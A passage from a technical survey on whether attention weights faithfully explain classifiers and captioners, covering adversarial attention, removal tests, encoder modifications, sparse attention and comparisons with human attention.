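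Wiegreffe and Pinter used the third test to evaluate the adversary's weights from the fourth. They reasoned that if these weights were a true alternative to the LSTM's, the small model should perform as well with either set. With weights from adversaries trained with λ = 0.001, it performed poorly on three datasets. On SST it scored 0.592, lower than if it had labelled every sentence positive. They conclude that the original attention had learned something about the words that the adversary's attention had lost.

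As before, if an adversary has moved the evidence from "waste" into the hidden state for "was", its weights will look useless when given to a model that receives only the word "was". Still, the result suggests that people would find an adversary's attention map odd, and that ordinary training tends to put weight on words that are informative by themselves. The diabetes result is also harder to interpret because the adversary at this setting was a worse classifier than the base model, scoring 0.690 against 0.775.

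On the anemia data, the adversary's weights did as well as the LSTM's, scoring 0.932 against 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter explain this outlier partly by the many positive cases in the data. They also suggest that a few telling words in the positive summaries make the original weights hard to replace, so this adversary stayed closer to the base model than the others did. Its divergence was 0.58, while the others' were above 0.61. That difference is small for so much of the explanation to depend on, and 0.58 is still a large divergence. Equal weights already scored 0.873 on this dataset, so performance also depended less on the learned weights. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard, the anemia model does have an alternative attention map that performs just as well.

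Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) found in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that developers can also train models whose attention maps mislead people about what the models rely on.

### AtteFa: a score from a single adversary

Wiegreffe and Pinter needed between 10 and 16 adversaries per dataset to draw their curves, and a curve is awkward to compare across models. Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, reduced the procedure to one adversary and one number, which they call AtteFa. They replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has one. They could then scale both terms to run from 0 to 1 and drop λ:

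L = TVD/0.5 − JSD/0.693

AtteFa = min( (TVD/0.5) / (JSD/0.693), 1 )

Wiegreffe and Pinter compute the distance between predictions from a single output number, so it is half the change in probability and cannot exceed 0.5. For the IMDB model with an LSTM, the distance between the adversary and the original was 0.038 for predictions and 0.691 for attention weights. Dividing each distance by its maximum gives a score of 0.076/0.997, or about 0.08. A low score means that the weights can change a lot while the predictions barely change.

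To check the score, Amini and Kosseim made artificial reviews of 50 to 100 words. A chosen number of the words express the right sentiment, and every other word is "something". They trained an LSTM and a word-by-word encoder, and averaged the results over nine random seeds.

| Dataset | AtteFa, LSTM | AtteFa, word by word |
|---|---|---|
| One informative word | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| Two informative words | 0.03 | 0.51 |
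| Ten informative words | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| Half the words informative | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| All words informative | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Diabetes | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Anemia | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| SST | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| IMDB | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| AG News | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.09 | 0.44 |

For the word-by-word encoder, the score generally falls as evidence becomes more plentiful, because attention can move from one informative word to another. This fits Jain and Wallace's conjecture that the diabetes diagnosis depended on the weights because only a few words reveal it. The LSTM scores lower than the word-by-word encoder on nearly every dataset, which Amini and Kosseim attribute to the LSTM's ability to copy information about one word into the hidden state for another.

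In the LSTM experiments, the trained adversaries did no worse than the text-by-text search. On IMDB, SST and AG News, the adversary's attention was about as far from the original as possible, yet its F1 was within 0.02 of the base model's. Even on the diabetes data, it scored 0.729 against the base model's 0.733, whereas F1 had dropped to 0.643 at the same divergence in the earlier experiment. Amini and Kosseim attribute the disagreement to their base model, which was weaker than Wiegreffe and Pinter's.

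The higher scores need more caution. The formula allows the adversary to stop matching the base model's predictions if its weights diverge enough. If it outputs the same probability for every text, and half of the texts are positive, its distance from a nearly perfect base model is 0.25, and with weights that hardly overlap its score is about 0.5. This seems to have happened with two to ten informative words. In the individual runs F1 was either 0 or 0.662, roughly what labelling every text negative or every text positive would give. So a score of 0.5 often means that the adversary failed to copy the base model, and the scale leaves little room for higher scores. The 0.82 for one informative word comes from an equally useless adversary whose weights diverged less.

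AtteFa is also limited to two-way classification with a single set of attention weights. Amini and Kosseim point out that with several heads, an adversary could appear to have changed its attention just by swapping the heads.

### Can attention be a causal explanation?

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, reach a more sweeping conclusion without running an experiment. They start from the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, in which an explanation has to show how the outcome would have differed if the factor it cites had been different. Researchers find this out by intervening on that factor, and the intervention must be "surgical", leaving the other relevant factors unchanged. If A affects C both directly and through B, researchers have to hold B fixed to find A's direct effect.

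Swapping attention weights looks like such an intervention. Grimsley and colleagues argue that it isn't one, for these reasons:

1. The attention layer receives its input from earlier layers, so the relevant system is attention together with those layers.
2. The experiments hold only some of the variables in this system fixed.
3. They are therefore not surgical, and nobody can establish a causal link between attention and the output in this way.

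They see Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection as an implicit version of the same point, and conclude that attention weights alone cannot causally explain a model's behavior. They call maps that appear to do so "causal fake news" and advise researchers to look for other kinds of explanation. Mathematics offers one kind. For example, a diagram of the bridges of Königsberg shows why nobody can cross each of them exactly once in a single walk.

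The second step is doubtful. Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed, and in their classifier the output layer receives only the average of those states. Only the weights differ, so the experiment seems to meet the requirement for a surgical intervention. It overrides the layer that normally sets the weights, but every intervention overrides the usual causes of the thing it changes, and we can still learn from it what effects that thing has.

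Grimsley and colleagues also write that changing selected weights does not change the output smoothly. In this classifier it does, because the score is a weighted sum and the probability is a smooth function of the score; only the final label jumps. They rule out explanation where researchers cannot manipulate or hold constant all the relevant variables. This objection fits neural networks poorly, because a programmer can read and set any number in the network and run it again, which is far more control than most scientists have over what they study.

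The argument by Grimsley and colleagues does work against the claim that most readers take from an attention map, that a word's weight shows the word's effect on the output. Changing the weight at "dull" reveals only the effect of that weight, while the word also reaches the output through the hidden states at other positions and through its influence on all the other weights. Grimsley and colleagues are right that attention weights alone do not explain causally how the input led to the output, but the reason is that the weights are only one step in the computation, not that experiments on them are impossible.

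This also separates their argument from Wiegreffe and Pinter's. *Attention is not not Explanation* objected that a model might never produce the substituted weights, which limits what substituting them can show. Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran another intervention, changing the training instead of the weights, and interpreted the results.

### What the two sides agreed on

Jain and Wiegreffe, who had been on opposite sides, soon worked together, and by 2023 they could list many points of agreement. Both groups had wanted faithful explanations of single predictions, both had found adversarial weights, though with varying success, and both thought that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the dataset and the model. They jointly concluded that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions. They added that without a ground truth, researchers have to convince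 others that they are testing the right requirements.

In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), the four researchers tried to avoid the problem by changing the design. They used one model's attention scores only to select some of the words, and a second model then classified the text from those words alone. The rest of the text cannot influence the classification, so a reader knows which words it was based on, but not why the first model selected them.

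## Serrano and Smith: removing attended items, and the effect of the encoder

Jain and Wallace tested attention weights by swapping them. At about the same time, Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attended hidden states instead. They treat an attention map as a ranking of how much each hidden state matters to the model's decision. If "dull" has a larger weight than "slow", the hidden state at "dull" should matter more, and removing the highest-ranked states should soon change the decision.

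### Removing states inside the network

Serrano and Smith run the encoder as usual, then set the attention weights of the chosen hidden states to zero, rescale the other weights to sum to one, and rerun the output layer. If the predicted label changes, they count it as a decision flip.

Suppose the states for "dull", "slow" and "film" have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Removing the state for "dull" leaves 0.24 and 0.09, and dividing these by their sum gives 0.73 and 0.27. Without this rescaling, the context vector would shrink toward zero in a way that never happens in training, and the output layer's response to it might be meaningless.

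This test is less demanding than deleting the word "dull" from the text. Deleting the word would make the encoder compute new hidden states for "slow" and "film", but in this test those states keep any information they contain from "dull". The weights only have to rank the vectors that go into the average. Serrano and Smith consider this the lowest standard that attention might be expected to meet.

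A short calculation shows what determines the effect of a removal. If state hᵢ has weight αᵢ, and r is the average of the other states under the rescaled weights, the context vector changes from αᵢhᵢ + (1 − αᵢ)r to r. The difference is

αᵢ (r − hᵢ)

A large weight is therefore not enough to make a state important. If the state resembles the average of the others, removing it changes almost nothing.

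Serrano and Smith trained classifiers on four datasets: Yahoo Answers questions with ten topics, IMDB reviews with ten ratings, and Amazon and Yelp reviews with five. Half of the models are hierarchical attention networks, whose last attention layer weights sentences. The other half are "flat" and weight all the words directly. For each dataset, they trained both kinds with a bidirectional recurrent encoder, with a convolutional encoder and with no encoder, for a total of 24 models.

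### Removing a single state

The first test compares the state with the largest weight to another state chosen at random. The table shows how often removing each one changed the label in the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, where each state represents a sentence.

| Dataset | Only the top state flips the label | Only the random state does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
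| Yahoo Answers | 8.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 89.6% |
| IMDB | 12.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 84.2% |
| Amazon | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 8.9% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 87.7% |

The top state matters more often than the random one, as expected. But this is an easy test, because by the formula above a state with a very small weight can hardly change the average.

In most texts, neither removal changes the label. Serrano and Smith found this surprising, since the texts average only 4 to 16 sentences, depending on the dataset. They suggest that the evidence is often spread across the text. For example, several sentences in a question about sports may each reveal the topic.

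They also measured smaller changes, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the output probabilities before and after each removal. Removing the top state nearly always had the larger effect, and most exceptions occurred when the two attention weights were nearly equal. But even when the top state's weight exceeded the randomly chosen state's by 0.4, the two removals often had almost the same effect.

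### Removing states until the label changes

In the second test, Serrano and Smith remove states one after another, from the top of a ranking downward, until the label changes. A good ranking should need few removals. Ideally they would compare it with the smallest set of states that flips the label, but a text of 100 words has more than 10³⁰ possible sets. Instead they tried three other rankings:

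- **Random order.**
- **Gradient.** The rate at which the probability of the predicted label rises as a state's attention weight increases.
- **Product.** That gradient multiplied by the attention weight itself.

A two-way classifier might have three states with attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each state alone would give a score of 0.2, 2 and −1 respectively, and a score above zero means "positive". The total score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.5. After each removal, the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Removing states in order of attention weight starts with the first state, which raises the score to 0.8, so the prediction changes only after a second removal. The gradient ranking starts with the second state, which lowers the score to −0.14 and changes the prediction immediately.

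In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, removing items by gradient ranking flipped the model's decision with fewer removals than the attention ranking on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. The product ranking often needed slightly fewer removals still. The attention ranking often needed fewer removals than a random order, but usually many more than the gradient or product ranking.

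If another ranking, such as one based on gradients, flips the label with fewer removals than the attention ranking, then attention has failed to find the smallest set of items that flips it. Serrano and Smith can show this without treating gradients as a ground truth, which they are not. This makes the result firmer than a low correlation between two measures, which leaves open which of them is wrong.

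The comparison favors the gradient in one respect. Because the gradient has a sign, ranking by it puts states that support the predicted label first and those that oppose it last. Attention weights have no sign, so a state can have a large weight because it is strong evidence against the predicted label. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that on a looser definition of importance, the top weights might identify the states that push hardest toward any label, but their test does not measure this.

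In 14 of the 24 models, removing just the state ranked highest by attention also flipped more labels than removing the one ranked highest by the gradient. For the flat recurrent model on IMDB, removing the top state flipped 14.6 percent of labels when states were ranked by attention, 11.0 percent by the gradient and 18.5 percent by the product of the two. The product flipped more labels than attention in all 24 models, so the weight does help when one also knows what the state contributes.

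With every ranking, a large share of the states often had to be removed before the label changed. In several cases, at least half of the texts kept their label until nearly every state was gone, even in flat models that attend to hundreds of words. Serrano and Smith point out that a list of hundreds of words is not much of an explanation, even if it is the smallest one that works.

The linear output layer suggests one reason for the late flips. If every hidden state by itself would give the label "sports", then "sports" has the highest score at each state and therefore also in any weighted average of them. No order of removal can change the label until the last state is gone, when Serrano and Smith replace the average with zeros. They left out the texts whose label still did not change. A late flip can therefore occur because the hidden states all support the same label, in which case no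 ranking could produce an earlier flip.

### Recurrent, convolutional and absent encoders

The evidence may be present at every position because the text repeats it or because the encoder has copied it. To find out which, Serrano and Smith compared models with a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder and no encoder. A recurrent encoder can carry information from one word to every position in the text. Their convolutional encoder combines each position with only two neighbors on either side, so one word can affect at most five states. Without an encoder, each state in a flat model is just the word's own vector.

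Flat models with the convolutional encoder needed far fewer removals than those with the recurrent encoder, and flat models without an encoder needed fewer still. The texts were the same, so the recurrent encoder must cause much of the spreading. Hierarchical models showed the same pattern more weakly, perhaps because two neighbors on either side already cover much of a text with only a few sentences.

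Removing just the top-weighted word from the flat models gives a less regular picture. The table shows how often this changed the label.

| Encoder | Yahoo Answers | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.3% | 14.6% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Convolutional | 7.2% | 17.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% |
| None | 6.5% | 27.9% | 27.3% | 15.5% |

On the review datasets, the top word matters most when there is no encoder. On the Yahoo questions, the pattern is reversed. Serrano and Smith suggest that the Yahoo model's decisions are more secure because words like "basketball" identify a topic much more clearly than "like" or "love" separates a rating of eight from one of nine.

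Without an encoder, attention ranked the states about as well as the gradient or better, though ranking by the product of the two still often flipped labels after fewer removals. Accuracy was 1.5 to 6.4 points lower than with the recurrent encoder, and the decisions were more fragile in general. In the hierarchical Amazon models, removing a random sentence changed the label in 19.8 percent of texts without an encoder and 5.4 percent with a recurrent one. Some of the faster flips therefore come from more fragile decisions and are not evidence in favor of the attention weights.

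### Why a hidden state is not its word

In a hypothetical example, a classifier reads "the film was dull". Only "dull" is evidence for a negative verdict, with a value of 4, and the other words have a value of 0. An encoder mixes the words, so that each state contains 0.4 of its own word's value and 0.2 of each other word's. Attention gives the state for "dull" a weight of 0.7 and the other states 0.1 each, and the classifier answers "negative" when the weighted sum of the states exceeds 0.5.

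| | the | film | was | dull | Total | Total without the state at "dull" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Mixing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.36 | 0.8 |

Without mixing, removing the state at "dull" changes the verdict. With mixing, the total stays above 0.5 whichever states we remove, as long as one is left. But deleting the word "dull" and rerunning the encoder would set every value to 0, so the verdict depends on the word but not on the hidden state at its position. Serrano and Smith connect their result to the German–English translation model whose attention was one word off.

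Clara Meister and colleagues measured the mixing directly in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* They used gradients to estimate how strongly each input word affects each hidden state, then computed the entropy of these influences for each state, scaled so that 0 means a single word has all the influence and 1 means all words have the same influence. Ordinary BiLSTMs scored 0.71 on IMDB, 0.75 on the hockey and baseball posts and 0.93 on SST. In a 179-word review, an even spread over about 40 words would score 0.71.

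Meister and colleagues also repeated Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training in two ways. When they kept the original BiLSTM's parameters and pushed its attention weights away from their original values, accuracy on IMDB fell from 0.90 to 0.76. When they trained a new model to attend differently, accuracy stayed at 0.90, although its attention weights were just as far from the original model's. They infer that the new model probably redistributed the information among its hidden states. This supports the suspicion that Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models stored evidence in new positions and that their odd-looking attention maps may have been accurate.

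### Making hidden states less alike

If the trouble lies in the encoder, changing the encoder might make attention maps more faithful. Mohankumar and colleagues, who had found that an LSTM's hidden states point in similar directions, tried two changes. The first, which they call the Orthogonal LSTM, removes from each new state the part that points in the direction of the earlier ones:

hₜ = ĥₜ − (ĥₜ · m / m · m) m

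Here ĥₜ is the state an ordinary LSTM would produce and m is the sum of the earlier states. If m is (2, 0) and the ordinary state is (3, 1), the new state is (0, 1). The second, the Diversity LSTM, is trained with a penalty for similar states, which is a less strict constraint.

Mohankumar and colleagues applied Serrano and Smith's removal test to both the ordinary LSTM and the new models. On several datasets, the ordinary LSTM changed its answer only after a large share of the states was removed, while the new models changed theirs much sooner. In question answering, even the ordinary LSTM changed its answer quickly, because it already attended to the answer word and the test removed that word's state early. When the task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, the new models still changed their answers late, which Mohankumar and colleagues attribute to the need to read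 the whole sentence.

Distinct states make the attention weights matter more to the output, but a state may not represent the word at its position. An encoder could move all the evidence from "dull" into the state at "was" and keep that state very different from the others. In a related test, Mohankumar and colleagues trained a second network to pick out a small set of words from which the classifier could still predict accurately, and measured how much attention these words received.

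| Dataset | Attention on the selected words, ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Share of words selected, ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 35% | 62% | 24% | 18% |
| IMDB | 47% | 76% | 22% | 17% |
| Amazon | 35% | 40% | 16% | 24% |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 28% | 76% | 23% | 31% |

On SST and IMDB, the Diversity LSTM put more attention on fewer words, which is good evidence that its weights better reflect which words matter. The Amazon result shows no improvement, because the selected set of words grew by half but received only a slightly larger share of attention.

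The attention maps also became more plausible. On Yelp, the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6 to 3.1 percent, and annotators preferred the Diversity LSTM's map for 72 percent of the sampled reviews on which they reached a decision.

The Diversity LSTM's accuracy was within about three points of the ordinary LSTM's on most datasets, but on the CNN questions it was 58.2 percent, compared with 63.1 for the ordinary LSTM. The Orthogonal LSTM scored 54.3 percent on the CNN questions and was 5.3 points below the ordinary LSTM on the diabetes data, but on the stories requiring two facts it scored 56.1 percent, compared with 40.1.

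Some of these tasks hardly need context. A word-by-word network with attention reached 80.05 percent on SST, slightly more than the Diversity LSTM's 79.95, and came within 0.3 points of it on IMDB. Someone who wants to see which words in a film review receive the most weight could therefore use the simpler network, where the weight at "dull" applies only to that word. This wouldn't work for question answering, since the word-by-word network scored only 37.4 percent on CNN.

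### Tying states to their words

Tutek and Šnajder worked on the link between a state and its own word. They reasoned that a classifier has no incentive to preserve the words, because training rewards only the right label. So they tried several ways of preserving them in a BiLSTM:

- **Concatenation** appends the word's vector to its hidden state. A variant adds the two vectors and gave similar results.
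- **Tying** penalizes the squared distance between each hidden state and its word's vector, averaged over the text.
- **Masked-word training** hides 15 percent of the words and also trains the encoder to predict them, while it learns to classify.

They judged the result mainly by how much F1 fell when they shuffled the attention weights of the finished model. A larger fall means that fewer alternative maps are compatible with the model's answers. These are averages over five runs with additive attention:

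| Dataset | Ordinary F1 | Loss when shuffled | Tying F1 | Loss when shuffled | Masked-word F1 | Loss when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 | 82.8 | 15.6 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 | 95.2 | 6.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 | 91.5 | 66.0 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 | 87.5 | 26.5 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 27.6 | 89.7 | 37.7 |

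Tying lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points and made the model depend much more on its attention weights. Masked-word training also increased this dependence, except with dot-product attention on SST and IMDB, where shuffling the weights then hurt performance slightly less. Concatenating the word's vector to the state made little difference except on 20 Newsgroups. It makes the vector available to the classifier, but the classifier can still rely on the part of the state that mixes in other words.

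Tutek and Šnajder also ran each hidden state through the output layer by itself, as if it had all the attention. In one SST sentence, nearly every state of the ordinary BiLSTM gave almost the same probability as the full prediction, even at neutral words. When states agree like this, removing some of them cannot flip the label. With tying, the probabilities at neutral words stayed close to 0.5. Tying lowered the average probability over all words from 0.71 to 0.59 on SST and from 0.89 to 0.62 on AG News.

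A fall in F1 shows that the weights matter, but the model could still store information about a word in the hidden state at another position. Tutek and Šnajder therefore also estimated the mutual information between words and hidden states, which measures how much a state reveals about the vector of the word at its position. On IMDB, tying raised this mutual information from 2.5 to 5.2 for the most frequent words. This supports interpreting a state's attention weight as the weight of the word at its position, although the state may also contain information from other words. Tutek and Šnajder say their methods are by no means foolproof.

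Deeper encoders make the original problem worse. With three LSTM layers, shuffling the ordinary model's weights lowered its score by only 0.7 points on SST and 1.4 on IMDB, and did not lower it on 20 Newsgroups. Tying still helped, as shuffling then lowered the scores by 13.9, 21.3 and 39.3 points respectively, but its effect was weaker than with one layer. Tutek and Šnajder had not tuned the deeper models separately and advise caution about these figures.

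### Scaling each word's contribution

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, left the encoder as it was and changed the average. They multiply each term by a score s that depends only on the word and is the same in every text:

c = α₁s₁h₁ + α₂s₂h₂ + … + αₙsₙhₙ

In the simplest version, the network learns one number for each word in the vocabulary, multiplies the word's vector by it and adds up the resulting components to get s. In sentiment classification, a word like "dull" can therefore get a large score wherever it occurs. Two other, more elaborate versions gave broadly similar results, except that one did poorly with BERT, a Transformer language model.

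Chrysostomou and Aletras remove words from the input and rerun the whole model, which is a harder test for attention than removing hidden states. The table shows the average share of words they had to remove to change the label, for the simplest version across five datasets.

| Encoder | By attention weight, original model | By attention weight, scaled model | By weight × gradient, original model | By weight × gradient, scaled model |
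|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59% | 46% | 52% | 29% |
| LSTM | 56% | 48% | 44% | 20% |
| GRU (a simpler recurrent network) | 57% | 45% | 43% | 16% |
| Convolutional | 45% | 47% | 27% | 16% |
| Word by word | 41% | 43% | 17% | 15% |

The improvement is large for the product of weight and gradient but much smaller for the attention weights alone. With most encoders, removing only the top-weighted word even flipped fewer labels than before. For the LSTM, the share of labels flipped fell from 6.2 to 4.8 percent.

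The formula suggests that this is because a word's share of the average now depends on α times s, so a map of α alone leaves out s. For example, if two words have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and scores of 0.5 and 3, their multipliers are 0.3 and 1.2, so the word with the lower weight counts four times as much. The gradient with respect to α does include s. The method therefore improves explanations that start from attention, but it does little for the attention maps that people usually look at.

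Classification performance fell little, if at all. With the simplest version, F1 fell by at most 0.02 and sometimes rose, by up to 0.06. Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that the product ranking in their scaled models needed fewer removals to flip the label than three standard importance measures in 40 of 50 comparisons. But they applied those measures to the original models, and scaling usually improved them too. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the scaled models' labels being easier to flip.

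### Sparse attention weights

Another proposal is to make most of the weights exactly zero, so that a map highlights only a few words. Softmax can't do this, but a function called sparsemax can. It subtracts the same threshold from every score and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the threshold so that the remaining weights sum to one. Scores of 1, 0.6 and 0 give softmax weights of 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. Sparsemax subtracts 0.3 and gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

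Meister and colleagues tested whether such weights identify the words that matter. They compared attention with leave-one-out importance by Kendall's τ, once for the hidden states and once for the input words. The results for the BiLSTM were:

| Dataset | Hidden states, softmax | Hidden states, sparsemax | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
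| 20 Newsgroups | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| SST | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Ranking the hidden states by sparse attention weight almost perfectly matches ranking them by the effect of removing each one. Much of this agreement is automatic, because removing a state with zero weight can't change the output. Agreement between the weights and the importance of the input words did not consistently improve. When importance was measured by gradients instead, agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.45 on SST but fell from 0.36 to 0.31 on IMDB, and in a small Transformer it fell on all three datasets.

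Meister and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume sparse attention makes a model more interpretable. They also suggest that sparsity may encourage the encoder to mix words more, but their entropy figures give little support for this. The BiLSTM's states had an entropy of 0.72 with sparsemax and 0.71 with softmax on IMDB, and sparsemax was slightly lower on the other two datasets. The simpler explanation is that the encoder mixes the words before attention is applied, and choosing fewer states afterwards does not separate them. They give no accuracies for the models with sparsemax, so it is unclear whether sparsity makes the models less accurate. They also cite a 2020 experiment by Treviso and Martins in which sparsity improved explanations, according to a different measure of quality.

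In a Transformer, attention moves information between words, so sparse weights can limit this mixing as well as the final selection. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) illustrates this with four-layer models that add two-digit numbers. An ordinary model and a sparse one both get the sums right, but the ordinary model's attention is widely dispersed. The sparse model attends first to the digits it has to add and then, in the next layer, to the carried digit only when there is one.

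That is a toy task with a known procedure, so the map is easy to check. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how researchers have since extended such training to language models, and lists the need to fine-tune the trained model as the method's main limitation. The clearer maps therefore come from the fine-tuned model, and using them to explain the original would require evidence that both models compute their answers in the same way.

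## Attention maps compared with human judgement

The experiments described so far changed a model's weights, hidden states or training and measured the effect on its output. Other studies use people to evaluate attention maps. Some check whether a map highlights where a person would look, others have people judge whether the map makes sense, and a few test whether seeing the map helps people predict what the model will do. A map can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

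### Uncovering a blurred photograph

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) recorded which parts of a photograph people consider necessary for answering a question about it. About 800 crowd workers saw blurred photographs, each with a question and its correct answer. They rubbed the mouse over the image to sharpen only the regions someone else would need to answer the question. For one photograph of a game, they sharpened the floor when the question was about the surface, and the player and racket when it was about the sport.

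In a pilot, other people answered 78.7 percent of the questions correctly from the partly sharpened photographs and 80.0 percent from the originals, so the sharpened regions contained nearly everything needed to answer them. But these were the regions the workers thought another person would need, which may differ from the regions the workers looked at themselves.

Das and colleagues reduced each map to a grid of 14 by 14 cells, ranked the cells by attention and correlated the rankings. Without ties, the rank correlation is

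ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of cells and d is the difference between a cell's two ranks. If one map ranks four cells 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, then ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Only the order counts, so a sharp map and a diffuse one can get the same score.

They compared the human maps with those of two question-answering models that use attention. They also tested a saliency model, which predicts where people look in a picture when they haven't been asked a question about it.

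| Map compared with the human maps | All human maps | Human maps away from the center |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Co-attention network (question level) | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Saliency model | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Fixed map of the image center | 0.458 | not reported |
| Another person's map | 0.623 | not reported |

A fixed map of the center agreed with people far better than either attention model did, even though it ignores the picture and the question. The objects people ask about tend to be in the middle. For the last column, Das and colleagues dropped every human map that correlated positively with the center map. The co-attention network then beat the saliency model, which they found promising. But this selection was bound to hurt the saliency model, whose maps correlate with the center map at 0.877. The attention models also lost most of their agreement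 with people, so the center had probably accounted for much of that agreement too.

The more accurate of the two attention models also matched human attention slightly better, and Das and colleagues wondered whether this would continue as models improved. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) found negative rank correlations between the same human maps and the focus regions of two much newer models, −0.201 for LLaVA-1.5 and −0.195 for LLaVA-OV. The paper also notes that a model's attention does not need to match a person's.

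### Eye movements

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, tracked the eyes of 49 people looking at 200 photographs. Some participants described the scene, and others said what a person in it was paying attention to. The researchers then trained four captioners on the same data, combining two kinds of image encoder with either an LSTM or a Transformer decoder. The version with a convolutional encoder and an LSTM is close to the design of Xu and colleagues.

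The LSTM decoders' attention maps reached 81 to 89 percent of the agreement between two people's gaze maps. The Transformer decoders reached 47 to 74 percent, even though each Transformer's map came from whichever of its 32 heads best matched human gaze. Agreement between people was itself low, with a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.27, and the best captioner's correlation with a person was 0.24.

Christian and colleagues averaged the weights over all the words of a caption, so a good match shows that people and the captioner favored similar areas overall, but not that the weight for "truck" was on the truck. The captioners with LSTM decoders best matched human gaze, but their attention depended less on what they had to describe than people's gaze did. Their maps for the two tasks correlated at about 0.75, compared with 0.66 for the human maps and 0.35 for the Transformers.

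### Boxes around the named objects

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016), in *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, tested attention on individual phrases. They used the Flickr30k photographs that have a box for each thing named in the captions. A word's score is the share of its attention weight inside the box:

attention correctness = Σ αᵢ, summed over the positions i inside the box

The score for a phrase such as "a group of people" is the highest score among its words. Uniform weights give a score equal to the fraction of the picture inside the box, so a large object gets a high score even from a map that highlights nothing.

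Liu and colleagues rebuilt the soft-attention captioner of Xu and colleagues and also trained a version on the boxes. For the second version, they added a penalty for weights that depart from the box, using the same formula as the attention loss of Ghader and Monz:

training loss = caption loss + λ × attention loss

| Phrases tested | Uniform weights | Ordinary training | Trained on boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
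| From human captions | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| From the model's captions, small objects | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| From the model's captions, medium objects | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| From the model's captions, large objects | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The lower three rows include only the roughly 900 phrases that also appeared word for word in a human caption, mostly cases where the captioner named the right thing. Even for these phrases, the ordinary model put three quarters of its weight outside the box when the object was small. The quarter inside is still twice the score of uniform weights, so the network had learned something about where objects are from captions alone.

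Training on boxes raised BLEU-4 from 20.1 to 21.0 on Flickr30k. Captions in the top third for attention correctness had a BLEU-4 score of 28.1, compared with 25.4 for the bottom third. Liu and colleagues conclude that more correct attention means better captions, but the second comparison is weak evidence for this because large objects automatically raise attention correctness, and pictures of them may also be easier to describe.

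A captioner can do well on this test without attention weights. Ramanishka and colleagues made maps from a captioner with no attention layers, and on human captions these maps scored higher than even the attention trained on boxes. Whether they beat the center of the picture depended on the type of object. For animals, the map's brightest point landed on the object 69.0 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for the center. For people, it did so 60.1 percent of the time, compared with 64.7 percent for the center.

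### Words that people mark

*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) used two collections of sentences in which annotators had marked the important words. One collection, GFBF, contains statements that one person or thing is good or bad for another. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive," for example, the annotators marked "hurt". The model, a BiLSTM with attention, receives the sentence and the two parties and classifies the relation between them.

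Zhong and colleagues checked words in order of attention weight, from highest to lowest, until they reached a marked word. They counted the words they checked ("probes") and added up the weights of the words ranked above the marked one ("mass"). If four words have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the marked word is third, there are three probes and the mass is 0.7. A random ranking would give a mass of about 0.5.

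On GFBF, the search took 8.0 probes on average and the mass was 0.80, so the attention systematically favored the wrong words, such as "Medicare" over "hurt" in the example. Yet this kind of model classified 80.4 percent of the relations correctly. When Zhong and colleagues also trained the attention to match the marked words, the search took 1.55 probes and accuracy rose to 88.7 percent. With marked words for only 100 training examples, the search took 1.73 probes.

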